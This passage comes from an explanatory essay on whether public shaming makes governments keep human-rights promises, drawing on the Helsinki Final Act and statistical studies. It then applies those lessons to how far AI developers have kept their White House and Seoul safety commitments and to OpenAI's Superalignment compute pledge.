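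In June 1993 the members agreed that the associated countries would join, and in March 1998 they opened detailed negotiations with five of them. *The Three Logics of EU Enlargement* records that the Union later grew to 25 members. Public support for enlargement was low and falling, so voters had not forced the reluctant governments to agree. Those governments also still had objections. At summits they hardly discussed whether the applicants should join, but they fought hard over minor trade concessions.

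Schimmelfennig had no direct evidence of what moved the reluctant governments. He relied on public statements and partly on the absence of open objections, which he took as a sign that shaming had silenced these governments. They may also have kept quiet because they expected to pay nothing for years, which he agreed made it easier for them to consent. Or they may have felt a real duty towards people they regarded as fellow Europeans. The memoirs of an adviser to President Mitterrand offer some support for entrapment, because they describe Mitterrand as feeling that resisting enlargement put him in a morally awkward position. But that feeling could have come from either guilt or concern for his reputation.

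### Belief or calculation?

The four accounts overlap, but they give different reasons for compliance:

| Account | Who applies the pressure | Why the target gives way |
|---|---|---|
| Keck and Sikkink | Local groups and their allies abroad | Outside pressure makes refusal costly |
| Risse and colleagues | The same groups, often over many years | Calculation at first, later belief and habit |
| Finnemore and Sikkink | Campaigners, then other states | Early adopters accept the argument; later ones want to belong and be respected |
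| Schimmelfennig | Other members of its community | Open opposition would damage its credibility |

A government that believes in its promise has a reason to keep it even when nobody is watching. If it only fears exposure, critics have to keep watching it, and it may try to recover its losses elsewhere, as the reluctant EU members did in trade negotiations. Critics can still achieve a good deal without changing anyone's beliefs, but finding out how often they succeed requires statistical tests rather than case studies.

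Entrapment also depends on a community that the target wants to remain in. France could not easily leave the European Community, and its partners remembered what it had said. An AI developer may be less constrained if its rivals abandon the same promise, because breaking it would no longer set the company apart.

### The Helsinki Final Act

Critics used the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a non-binding text, against the governments that signed it. Thomas (2001) argued in *The Helsinki Effect* that the Act's human rights norms contributed directly to the end of communism in Eastern Europe.

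The leaders of 35 states signed the Helsinki Final Act in August 1975, after two years of negotiations between the Western and Soviet blocs. They agreed that it was not eligible for registration as a treaty with the United Nations. Soviet leaders chiefly wanted the West to accept Eastern Europe's post-war borders. According to Macmillan's *Human Rights Under the Helsinki Accords*, Eastern leaders were pleased to have finally secured this, and agreed in return to recognise a long list of rights. Western negotiators insisted that they had not formally recognised the borders, and that countries could still change them peacefully.

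The human rights provisions looked easy to evade. In Principle VII the signatories promised to respect "freedom of thought, conscience, religion or belief", but in Principle VI they promised not to intervene in one another's internal affairs. A government accused of abuses could reply that its treatment of its own citizens was an internal affair. According to a review of *The Helsinki Effect*, most people expected the non-intervention principle to prevail. Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, had told President Ford in 1974 that the negotiations were "meaningless".

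Two practical commitments were important. First, each government promised to publish the full text at home. According to World History Commons, every East European signatory did so, and citizens then began to petition for the rights in the text. Second, the signatories agreed to meet again to review progress, which gave anyone collecting evidence of violations a deadline and an audience. The first review meeting took place in Belgrade from October 1977 to March 1978, according to the National Defense University.

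In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and a few other dissidents founded the Moscow Helsinki Group. The group based its work on the human rights provisions of the Final Act, according to New World Encyclopedia's *Helsinki Accords*. Members collected reports of religious persecution, political imprisonment and other abuses, and sent them to the governments that had signed the act. Activists in Ukraine, Lithuania, Georgia and Armenia formed similar groups. In Czechoslovakia, the playwright Václav Havel and more than 200 others launched Charter 77 in January 1977 to call on the government to respect the rights it had accepted at Helsinki and in United Nations agreements.

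The Final Act allowed these groups to present themselves as citizens asking the state to keep its promises. People who disagreed about religion, nationalism or socialism could make the same request. The Act also gave foreigners a reason to get involved. In 1976 the US Congress set up a commission to monitor compliance, and in 1978 Americans founded Helsinki Watch, which later became Human Rights Watch. Soviet dissidents could send evidence to Washington and have American diplomats raise it with Soviet officials, much as in the boomerang pattern.

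None of this protected the people who had relied on the promise. The KGB arrested Orlov in February 1977, months before the Belgrade meeting, and a court later sentenced him to seven years in a labour camp and five in internal exile. Another founding member, Anatoly Shcharansky, received thirteen years. In Czechoslovakia the philosopher Jan Patočka, one of Charter 77's first spokesmen, died in March 1977 after long police interrogations, and Havel spent most of 1979 to 1983 in prison. The Belgrade meeting's concluding document did not mention human rights. By September 1982 the authorities had imprisoned or exiled so many members of the Moscow group that the few still free announced its closure.

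Western criticism failed to shame Soviet leaders into compliance. They did not need to be seen as liberals the way France needed to be seen as a good European, and they were willing to look like hypocrites. The Helsinki Final Act had more effect on other people, by giving dissidents a common cause and foreign governments a continuing reason to complain.

It is much harder to say how far this contributed to the revolutions of 1989. Thomas argues that the Final Act gave opposition groups a common platform and helped make one-party rule unsustainable, though he does not present it as the only cause. Czechoslovakia fits his argument well, since Charter 77's signatories helped lead the movement that negotiated the end of communist rule there, and Havel became president in December 1989.

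The historian Stephen Kotkin was more sceptical, arguing in *Uncivil Society* (2009) that, outside Poland, organised opposition was too small to bring down the regimes. In his view, the communist establishments collapsed from within, burdened by debts to the West and unable to rely on Soviet troops once Mikhail Gorbachev decided not to use them. Kotkin's account explains the timing better, since the Final Act had been in place for fourteen years when communist governments fell within months of one another, including some that faced very little organised opposition. Thomas's account better explains why Czechoslovakia already had opposition leaders with a public programme and contacts abroad when Soviet support disappeared.

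## Does naming and shaming change what states do?

The Helsinki Final Act is a single case, and nobody can observe how the same governments would have behaved without it. Political scientists have therefore compared many governments that faced different levels of criticism over human rights. Their results suggest that criticism alone seldom stops killing or torture, and that some governments become more violent after it. Governments have responded better when other states joined the criticism, or when it came from a friendly state.

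### What shamed governments did next

*Sticks and Stones* (Hafner-Burton, 2008) was the first global statistical test of naming and shaming, covering 145 countries from 1975 to 2000. It measured publicity from three sources: Amnesty International's press releases and reports, articles about human rights in Newsweek and The Economist, and resolutions of the UN Commission on Human Rights, whose members were governments. An index from 0 to 3 counted how many of these sources had criticised a country in a given year.

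She measured abuses on two scales. One ran from 0 to 8 and covered political terror, which includes murder, torture, forced disappearance and political imprisonment. The other ran from 0 to 6 and covered violations of political rights, such as rigged elections. In simplified form, her model was:

abuse this year = a × abuse in earlier years + b × shaming last year + other factors

The other factors included wealth, population, war, democracy and whether the country had ratified the relevant treaties. Compared with what the country's record would predict, abuses fell after criticism if b is negative and rose if b is positive.

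Each additional source of criticism went with a rise in terror of about a twentieth of a point on the scale (b = 0.055), which is too small to distinguish from chance. But when Hafner-Burton looked at types of terror separately, she found statistically significant increases in torture and disappearances. Terror was also higher five years after the criticism, by about a fifth of a point for each source. Violations of political rights fell after criticism. The fall was too small to be significant after one year but was significant after three, and the result after five years was borderline.

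Hafner-Burton also tested whether democracies, and countries that had ratified human rights treaties, responded better to criticism. Democracies did not, and countries that had ratified the treaties often did worse on political rights afterwards. Those that had ratified the Convention Against Torture were more likely than those that had not to increase killings of their citizens after criticism. These results count against the expectation that a public promise makes a government easier to shame.

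One explanation is that some reforms are easier than others. A president can hold an election or sign a law, but may have little control over police officers, prison guards or armed groups. Hafner-Burton also argues that some rulers make a visible reform to satisfy foreign critics, then use terror to cancel its effect.

She found both patterns in Nigeria. After General Sani Abacha seized power in 1993, Amnesty, the Western press and the UN condemned him. He held local elections and made a few other small improvements to political rights, but he also terrorised citizens to keep them away from the polls. After Abacha died, Olusegun Obasanjo won the presidency, opened investigations into past abuses and fired some of the top military officials. But he could not stop ethnic and local fighting, which killed almost 1,000 people within a few months of the transition.

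Shaming in Nigeria might have looked like a success to a researcher who studied only elections and a failure to one who studied only violence. The same problem could arise with any promise that has several parts, if the target can improve the part critics watch and neglect the rest.

### The selection problem

The statistics are hard to interpret because critics do not choose their targets at random. If they mostly shame the worst offenders, shamed governments will have worse records than others even when the criticism helps.

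Comparing each government with its own past removes only some of this bias. Suppose a government scores 5 on the terror scale and is preparing a crackdown that would raise its score to 7. Critics protest the first arrests, and the government holds back enough that its score reaches only 6. The criticism has kept the score a point lower than it would have been, but in the data it is followed by a rise from 5 to 6.

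The penalty cutoff in Johnson's study of workplace safety largely avoided this problem, but Hafner-Burton had no such cutoff. She looked for instruments, which are factors that affect how much criticism a country receives but do not otherwise affect its abuses. For terror, she used the size of the country's armed forces and the share of votes it missed in the UN General Assembly. For political rights, she added American military aid and development aid.

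The instruments for political rights predicted criticism fairly well, and shaming was again estimated to reduce violations, though the result was only weakly significant. The instruments for terror predicted criticism poorly, and Hafner-Burton advised particular caution about those results. Shaming was still estimated to increase terror, but the estimate was far from statistically significant. A large army may also make repression easier, which would make army size an invalid instrument.

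The worst offenders did not always attract the most criticism. In 2000, eleven countries had the worst possible score for terror, but only three of them, China, Russia and Sierra Leone, were among the targets of Amnesty's ten most intense campaigns. The United Kingdom and the United States were also among the ten. Research that Hafner-Burton cites found that Amnesty reported more on powerful countries and on those whose abuses involved Western governments, for instance through military aid. The choice of targets could therefore make shaming look either more or less effective than it is. If critics pick countries where they expect to have some influence, shaming will look more effective than it would be elsewhere.

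Criticism may also distort measurements of abuse by bringing more journalists and investigators to a country, who may record abuses that others would have missed. Hafner-Burton accepts that problems with reporting could explain her results, and that shamed governments might have used even more terror without the criticism. Her study is good evidence that publicity does not reliably stop political terror, but much weaker evidence that publicity causes it.

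### Critics with allies

Murdie and Davis, in *Shaming and Blaming* (2012), asked whether criticism works better when others add to the pressure. They used data on shaming by more than 400 human rights organisations. According to OpenGlobalRights' summary for general readers, *Shaming and blaming*, the sample included roughly 130 states between 1992 and 2004, with about 1,300 observations, each covering one country in one year.

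Murdie and Davis used Reuters news reports that a project had coded by who did what to whom. For example, the dataset records a demand for action on 1 November 2001, with Human Rights Watch as its source and the Macedonian government as its target. They then compared these events with each government's respect for physical integrity rights, such as freedom from torture and political killing.

Shaming by human rights organisations made no difference on its own. It was followed by improvements when many such organisations also worked inside the country, or when foreign governments, international bodies or individuals abroad put pressure on the same target. The effect was larger with both. Outside pressure mattered more than local organisations, and with enough of it, improvement was likely even in countries where no human rights organisation operated.

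This supports the boomerang pattern, in which local groups gain influence through allies abroad, but it also suggests that foreign allies can have some effect when a government has shut out local groups.

Murdie and Davis's results are harder to reconcile with Hafner-Burton's. Her index of shaming was highest when Amnesty, the press and a UN body all criticised the same country, yet such broad criticism did not reduce terror. This may be because a magazine article adds publicity but no leverage, whereas a foreign government can withhold aid or trade. The UN Commission was also a weak source of pressure, since Hafner-Burton describes it as full of despots and lacking legitimacy. The two studies covered different years and measured shaming differently, so their results don't directly contradict each other.

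Selection affects this study too. Foreign governments may join a campaign when they sense that the target is about to give way, so their pressure will appear to have caused a change that was already coming. Human rights organisations are also likely to be more common where governments tolerate them, and those governments may be more willing to reform. Finally, Reuters could report only the criticism that its journalists heard about and considered newsworthy.

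Kinzelbach and Lehmann (2015) reviewed the academic research in *Can Shaming Promote Human Rights* and drew practical advice from it. They recommended that critics work out in advance where a government is vulnerable, how it is likely to defend itself and which allies they need. They also urged close coordination with local groups and thought international organisations could do more to act at the same time.

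### Friends and rivals

Some statistical evidence is more encouraging. *The relational politics of shame* (Terman and Voeten 2017) cites several studies that found shaming can improve compliance, including Krain's 2012 work on mass killing. But earlier researchers had usually recorded only whether or how often critics shamed a country, without distinguishing between critical governments. Terman and Voeten wanted to know whether it mattered which government made the criticism.

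They studied the Universal Periodic Review, in which UN members examine one another's human rights records. The government under review presents a report on itself. Other governments then have 140 minutes in total to comment and make recommendations, and the government under review must say publicly which it accepts. It has four and a half years to act on them before its next review. The review began in 2008, after the UN abolished the Commission on Human Rights, which had lost credibility because members used it to protect themselves and attack others.

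Terman and Voeten analysed 41,066 recommendations and graded them by severity. Governments accepted 96% of the mildest, which offered praise or asked for very little, 84% of those that encouraged general effort, and only 56% of those that asked them to change their behaviour.

The researchers then looked at four ties between the critic and its target: similar voting at the UN, a military alliance, arms sales and foreign aid. Governments were gentler with their partners. Recommendations were 0.13 points milder on a three-point scale when two governments' foreign policies agreed more closely by one standard deviation (a typical difference). But governments were more likely to accept a recommendation from a partner than one with the same substance from a government with fewer ties to them.

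Terman and Voeten explain this by what criticism reveals about the critic's motives. A government expects its enemies to attack it, so it can dismiss their criticism as an attempt to damage its reputation. Accepting their advice might even look like surrender. A friend has little to gain from criticising and risks harming a useful relationship, so its criticism suggests that it really cares about the issue. The target may then give way to protect the relationship.

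The governments with the most influence are often the least willing to use it. In 2015, when Saudi Arabia was in line to chair a UN human rights panel and planned to behead a young dissident, a US State Department official welcomed the appointment, adding, "We're close allies."

Governments do not always carry out the recommendations they accept, and Terman and Voeten say that their findings cannot show how the reviews affected human rights inside each country. They cite UPR Info, a non-profit that tracks the process, which calculated that governments had at least partly implemented 48% of accepted recommendations after two and a half years, compared with 19% of the others. Publicly accepting a recommendation may make a government more likely to carry it out, as the theory of rhetorical entrapment predicts, or governments may accept the recommendations they already intended to follow.

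A similar doubt applies to criticism from friendly governments. Time for comments is short, so the government under review has a reason to invite its friends to speak. Some of those friends may suggest only changes they know it is willing to make. Terman and Voeten controlled for the subject and severity of each recommendation, but a three-point scale cannot capture everything diplomats know about one another's plans.

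### Backlash

Criticism from a rival can cause a backlash, in which a group rallies behind the target and the target's leaders gain support by refusing to change. An essay in Public Seminar, an online magazine, gives an example from 2014, when Senator Ted Cruz introduced a resolution to rename the street outside the Chinese embassy in Washington after the dissident Liu Xiaobo. Some people in China responded by urging their government to rename the American embassy's address in Beijing "Snowden Street", after the man who had leaked US surveillance secrets. The essay argues that shaming often provokes such resistance and makes human rights practices worse, depending on the relationship between the critic and the target.

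Backlash depends on how a leader's citizens react to foreign criticism. Citizens who dislike a policy may still resent hearing a foreign rival condemn it, particularly if they take the criticism as an insult to their country. Domestic opponents of the policy then risk looking disloyal, and a leader who might have given way quietly faces citizens who would see any concession as weakness.

Leaders can also try to create a backlash. According to Hafner-Burton, Abacha issued a book and a video called "Not in Our Character", which blamed Nigeria's bad image on people who had become tools of foreign propaganda. His government also organised supposedly spontaneous rallies in his support. This shows he saw some advantage in presenting criticism of himself as an attack on Nigeria, but it doesn't show that many Nigerians believed him.

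Abuses can also increase without any such rallying. The spiral model allows for this, since a government may attack an opposition that foreign support has emboldened. The Economist suggested that something similar happened in Nigeria in 1998, when coverage of mass demonstrations in Indonesia encouraged Nigerians to protest and security forces shot some of them. Although such a crackdown looks much like a backlash in national statistics, critics would need to respond to it differently. They might reduce a backlash by letting the target's friends or its own citizens speak first, but in a crackdown those citizens are the people in danger.

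### An experiment with pledges

None of these researchers could decide which governments would face criticism. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) could control who faced it in the laboratory experiment they report in *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*. They designed it to test the approach of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change, under which countries choose their own pledges and submit to a review of their progress. Safety frameworks resemble this arrangement in one respect, since each developer writes its own rules.

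The researchers recruited 195 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany and divided them into groups of five. Each player had five black chips worth €0.10 each and fifteen red chips worth €1 each, and could keep each chip or contribute it to the group. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each player. If the group contributed 50 or fewer of its 100 chips, every player lost €20. Above 50, each further chip reduced the chance of that loss by two percentage points, reaching zero at 100.

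This gave players a strong temptation to let others pay. Once a group had passed 50 chips, contributing another red one cost its owner €1 and raised each player's expected earnings by €0.45 (€0.05 from the payment and €0.40 from the lower risk of losing €20). The group's expected earnings rose by €2.25 before subtracting the €1 cost, but the player who gave up the chip could expect to be €0.55 worse off.

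Players proposed targets for the group, and the median proposal became the target. Each player then pledged an amount and contributed in two rounds. Neither the target nor the pledges were binding, and everyone could see what the others had done. In some groups, players also graded one another on the German school scale, where 1 is very good and 6 is insufficient. Depending on the group, they did this after the pledges, between the two rounds or at the end. The grades did not affect earnings.

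Grading raised players' pledges but had much less effect on their contributions. Pledges were higher in all three versions with grading than in the groups without it, although some of the differences were only weakly significant. Contributions did not differ significantly when players gave grades after the pledges or between the rounds. When they gave grades at the end, average contributions were 19% higher, at about 69 chips compared with 58. If real, that increase would cut the chance of the €20 loss from 84% to 62%, but it was only borderline statistically significant.

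Grades given at the end came too late to correct anyone's behaviour, so any effect must have come from players expecting them. The statistical analysis found no direct effect of review on contributions, only an indirect one. Players who expected a review set higher targets, which led to higher pledges. Higher pledges led players to expect more from one another, and those who expected more from others contributed more themselves.

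In all versions of the game, players gave less on average than they pledged. Those who pledged little almost always gave little, but those who pledged a lot did not reliably give a lot. A few free riders could also make the whole group worse off, because players who had been willing to cooperate gave less in the second round after seeing others give almost nothing in the first.

In the final review, players gave worse grades to those who broke their promises. Among players who had contributed the same amount, those who had pledged more were graded worse. The prospect of criticism does not seem to have discouraged promises, since players who knew that a final review was coming pledged more than players who faced no review. Players also judged themselves generously, giving themselves an average grade of 2.4 (lower is better), while their peers gave them 3.6.

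A game between anonymous students cannot reproduce the pressures on a government. The players knew one another only by letters, so a bad grade could not affect their reputations after the game. On the other hand, they all knew exactly who had kept their word, which is rare in international politics. The experiment was also small, with only nine or ten groups for each version. Barrett and Dannenberg concluded that countries should combine pledge and review with other measures, because pledge and review seemed harmless but was unlikely to change free riders' behaviour on its own.

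### From states to companies

These studies tested governments and students, so applying their results to AI developers is a matter of inference. Some of the conditions under which shaming worked seem likely to hold for a company, while others hold only in part:

| Condition that helped | Does it plausibly hold for a company? |
|---|---|
| Powerful outsiders add to the pressure | In part. Customers, investors and governments have leverage, but many of them may not care about the broken promise |
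| Groups inside the target add to the pressure | Often. Staff can object, refuse work or leave |
| The critic is a valued partner | Yes, but partners have commercial reasons to keep quiet |
| The target is able to comply | Usually, if the promise concerns testing, publication or release; less so if it requires safeguards that nobody has invented |
| The reform does not threaten the leaders' hold on power | It depends on how much the company would lose to its rivals |

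The clearest advantage that critics of companies have is probably that companies are able to comply. Obasanjo could not order ethnic militias to stop fighting, but a chief executive can normally postpone a product launch or publish a test result, so a company that breaks such a promise has usually chosen to break it.

Staff are the closest equivalent to the domestic groups in Murdie and Davis's study. They are in much less danger than dissidents were in Abacha's Nigeria, although they can lose their jobs. But unlike human rights organisations, which exist to oppose abuses, employees joined the company to help it succeed, and some own shares in it. They can also leave far more easily than citizens can leave a country, and while a resignation may hurt the company, it also removes an internal critic.

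Employees might also rally behind their employer if critics attack the company's motives or treat everyone who works there as complicit. This backlash would probably be weaker than the kind nationalism can produce, because few customers or investors feel as loyal to a company as citizens do to their country. A developer could still appeal to national feeling if its critics were foreign, or if it could argue that restraint would help a rival country.

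Terman and Voeten's results suggest that a company will take criticism more seriously from a major customer, an investor or a research partner than from a competitor or a long-standing opponent. A company can dismiss a competitor's complaint as marketing, much as a government dismisses criticism from its enemies. But its partners may soften their public criticism for the same reason allied governments do.

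Competition makes the comparison with states less reliable. A government that stops torturing prisoners does not normally lose its citizens to a neighbour that continues, but a developer that delays a model for safety tests may lose customers to a competitor that does not delay. Competition can also increase the pressure to comply, but only if customers care about a broken promise and can switch to a competitor that has kept its own.

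Customers can usually punish a company faster than citizens can punish a government, because many can switch suppliers without waiting for an election or risking arrest. But customers mainly want a product that works, and a breach that worries safety researchers may not affect how well the product works. Large customers may also have built their systems around one developer's models and find it expensive to switch.

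The human rights studies have no close equivalent to a company's owners, who can replace its leaders and so have more direct power over it than most foreign critics have over a government. Owners may use that power to protect the company's reputation, but they may also press it to release a model early.

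## How many of their promises have AI developers kept?

Nobody has checked every promise, but the evidence on the two big joint pledges shows a mixed record. On average, companies that signed the 2023 White House commitments could show that they had done about half of what they promised. In Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025, and ten of them had at least a draft by March 2025. The best-known grades for AI companies mostly measure how safe a company's practices are or how good its framework is, so a company can get a bad grade without breaking a promise.

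### The White House commitments

Wang and colleagues, from Brown, Harvard and Stanford universities, turned the eight White House commitments into 30 indicators, each quoting a passage of the pledge. They scored each of the 16 signatories 1 on an indicator if they found evidence that the company had done what the passage describes, and 0 if they didn't. They counted only evidence the company itself had published by 31 December 2024, not leaks or press reports.

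One indicator comes from the promise to limit access to model weights to "those whose job function requires it". To earn the point, a company had to show that it restricts access to the weights themselves, not just to data or code. OpenAI earned it by describing an internal service called AccessManager, which controls access to sensitive resources, including weights. Anthropic did not earn it because, although it discussed tools for managing access in its Responsible Scaling Policy, it did not specifically say that it restricted access to the weights. Anthropic may well have done so, and one more sentence in the policy might have earned it the point.

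The average score was 53%, or 52% in the abstract that Wang and colleagues published. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points and Apple last with four. Some commitments did far better than others:

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarks or similar marks for AI-generated sound and images | 4 | 92% |
| Public reports on capabilities and limits | 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
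| Sharing information about risks | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 17% |

The 92% average for watermarking overstates compliance, because eight of the companies made no models that produce sound or images and automatically received full marks. The other eight averaged 84%, still higher than the average for any other commitment. Every company reported its models' capabilities, but companies have a commercial reason to do that anyway. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology, and only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

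On weight security, companies earned eight of a possible 48 points, all of which went to Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other 11 companies scored zero. The paper's detailed tables exempt one of them, Palantir, because it does not appear to develop frontier models, and this raises the average to 23%. A company that scored zero may still protect its weights, and companies have good reason to keep quiet about security, since details could help a thief. But at least one company disclosed enough to satisfy each of the three indicators, so the others could probably have said more without much risk.

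Early signatories scored higher. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while the eight that joined that September averaged 45%. Apple, the last to sign, had only five months before the cut-off. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's usual practices were already closer to the pledge's terms.

Membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, could also explain the gap. Six of the seven early signatories were members, and they averaged 74%. The seventh, Inflection, was not a member and scored 37%, which is closer to the later group, but one company is too few to show whether membership made the difference. Membership also earned points directly, because the researchers accepted it as evidence that a company shared information about risks.

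### What the scores cannot show

Under these rules, a company that keeps a promise without saying so scores the same as one that breaks it. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything about their own conduct. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but defend their approach on the grounds that the companies made their promises publicly and say they support transparency. The scores are therefore a good measure of what companies can show they have done, but a less precise measure of whether they kept their promises.

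A company could also earn a point for something it did badly. Meta got credit for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. OpenAI received full marks for red-teaming, largely because of its system card for a model called o1. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the pledge, cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed the internal tests of an earlier model, GPT-4o, into a single week. The researchers could not consider such reports under their rules.

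Transformer also interviewed Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses AI companies. He said that most companies technically met most of the commitments, but often weakly. Google, Microsoft and Meta, for example, paid outsiders to report flaws but excluded jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Transformer reported that OpenAI's scheme excluded problems with its models altogether. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI both points for this commitment because they read the scheme as covering such problems. Either OpenAI changed the scheme between the two assessments, or one of them is wrong.

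Even members of the research team often disagreed in this way. Two of them separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363 (76%). They attributed much of the disagreement to vague wording in the commitments and uneven detail in the companies' documents. If two colleagues using the same criteria disagree on about a quarter of their judgements, a company accused of breaking one of these promises will often have a respectable defence, so q in the deterrence condition is low.

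Companies also tend to judge their own compliance generously. Meta claimed to have met the commitment to share information by publishing material about its models, which anyone could already read. Salesforce claimed credit for rewarding people who find flaws, but did not say whether the rewards covered flaws in its AI systems. Wang and colleagues rejected both claims.

The study cannot show what the companies would have done if they had never signed. The 53% surely includes some conduct that they had planned anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report on their progress six months after making a commitment, partly so that outsiders can see whether it changed anything.

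### The Seoul deadline

The promise to publish a safety framework is much easier to check, because anyone can look for the document. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), which appeared four months after the Seoul summit, counted four companies with frameworks. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, had eleven by March 2025, the month after the deadline. All seven additions came from companies that had signed at Seoul, which suggests the promise had some effect.

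Ten of the 16 original signatories were on the list by then: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. The six without a framework were IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.

METR marked xAI's framework "Draft", so a stricter count would be nine. xAI could point to the draft without yet adopting its rules, and it published the final version only after the deadline. The promise also required each framework to set thresholds for intolerable risk. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group that checks whether AI companies keep their promises, reported on 19 February that most signatories had not delivered every component. It named Meta and xAI, which had published something, and Mistral, which had not.

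Progress then slowed. Nvidia's framework was the only addition to METR's count by December 2025, although the pledge had 20 signatories by then. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) still listed Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) as signatories that had not published a framework.

Mistral and Z.ai are both more than a year late with their safety frameworks, and neither could plausibly argue that it has met the deadline. In the deterrence condition, p and q are both close to one, so the most likely explanation is that C is small. Mistral's customers and investors have not penalized it enough for the missing document. Mistral may also have a framework that the public has not seen, since it has signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which asks developers to give one to a regulator. Z.ai largely defers to Chinese regulation on safety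 and may see little need for its own framework.

### How good are the frameworks?

A company that published its framework on time may still have promised very little. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, rated the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria. They did the work at SaferAI, a non-profit that wants AI developers to manage risk the way the aviation and nuclear industries do. The criteria come from an earlier proposal by Siméon Campos, who also co-wrote this paper, and his colleagues, so the scores measure how closely each framework matches SaferAI's view of what a framework should contain.

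None of them matched it closely. Anthropic's framework scored highest at 34%, Cohere's lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues point out that low scores are to be expected in an industry that has only just started managing such risks, while the industries they compare it with have had decades of practice. But they also calculated that a company could score 54% simply by copying the best practice on each criterion from its competitors:

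| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from copying the best of each |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides, and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment: safeguards against the risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identification: finding the risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis: measuring risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |

The largest gap is in governance, where the necessary practices already exist in other industries. Only Anthropic described an executive responsible for risk in any detail, and seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit. A risk executive or internal auditor would be well placed to notice if a company was about to break its own rules. The gap is smallest in analysis, where some of the methods may not exist yet. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate.

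These ratings measure what the frameworks promise rather than compliance, and Stelling and colleagues warn that a company's actual practice may differ. A weak framework is easier to comply with. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, including pausing development. A company that has promised only to consider a pause can keep that promise without pausing. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the vague wording makes it hard to tell whether a company has kept its commitments, which limits the use of the frameworks for holding it to account.

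Ratings of this kind can still add to public pressure. They show critics which companies have promised least, and make it harder for a company to claim that a stronger promise is impractical when a competitor has already made it.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that aims to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, takes a broader view. It has published four editions of its index since 2024. For the July 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and grouped it under 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. They used public documents, news reports and a survey sent to all nine companies, five of which answered.

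Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A+ to F. Each expert graded the areas that matched their expertise, and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each area, and then averaged the six areas to give an overall score, where 4.3 is the maximum. The table adds each company's record on the Seoul promise, also from the index:

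| Company | Grade | Score | Signed at Seoul? | Framework published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | Yes | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | No | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | No | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Yes | No |

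The grades do not closely track whether companies kept their promises. Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek got lower grades for not publishing a framework, although they never signed the Seoul commitments and so broke no promise. Z.ai signed but did not publish a framework, yet it ranked above xAI, which signed and published one. The experts gave xAI a failing grade partly because its chatbot, Grok, had reportedly generated sexual images of children on a large scale, which is a serious reason to mark a company down regardless of what it had promised.

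Only a few of the index's 37 indicators measure whether companies kept their promises. One is whether a company signed the Seoul commitments and published a framework. The rest cover matters such as how models perform on safety tests, how the company treats whistleblowers and whether it works with the military. The four indicators on safety frameworks follow SaferAI's categories and draw on its evidence, so the index and SaferAI's ratings are not independent.

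The institute also promotes its own policies. It urges companies to adopt measurable thresholds and independent audits, and to restore pause commitments that, in its view, four of the leading developers have weakened. Another indicator records whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. A company that refuses to endorse the statement has not broken a promise. The experts are independent of the institute, but some also campaign on AI. Sneha Revanur, for example, founded Encode, a youth organisation that advocates regulation.

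None of this makes the grades wrong, but it does mean that the evidence sheets behind them, which the institute publishes, are a better guide to whether a company keeps its word. The sheets have gaps too, because the institute could not check companies' claims independently and had to assume that official reports were truthful. It did not assess how well companies protect their model weights, because they so rarely disclose this. Protecting weights was also the commitment on which the White House signatories scored worst.

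### A promise that outsiders could not check

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a new Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". AI researchers need compute, or processing power, to run experiments, and it is usually scarce inside AI companies.

Fortune (2024) reported the following May that the team had never received it. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told the magazine that the team got far less, and that this came from OpenAI's ordinary compute budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. Quartz's summary of the reports said OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for processors. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Quartz's request for comment. The sources were anonymous, but their accounts agreed.

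Outsiders could not have discovered this unless employees talked. To check the promise, they would have needed to know how much compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 and how much the team had used since, and OpenAI published neither figure. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, could at least search for documents about the White House commitments.

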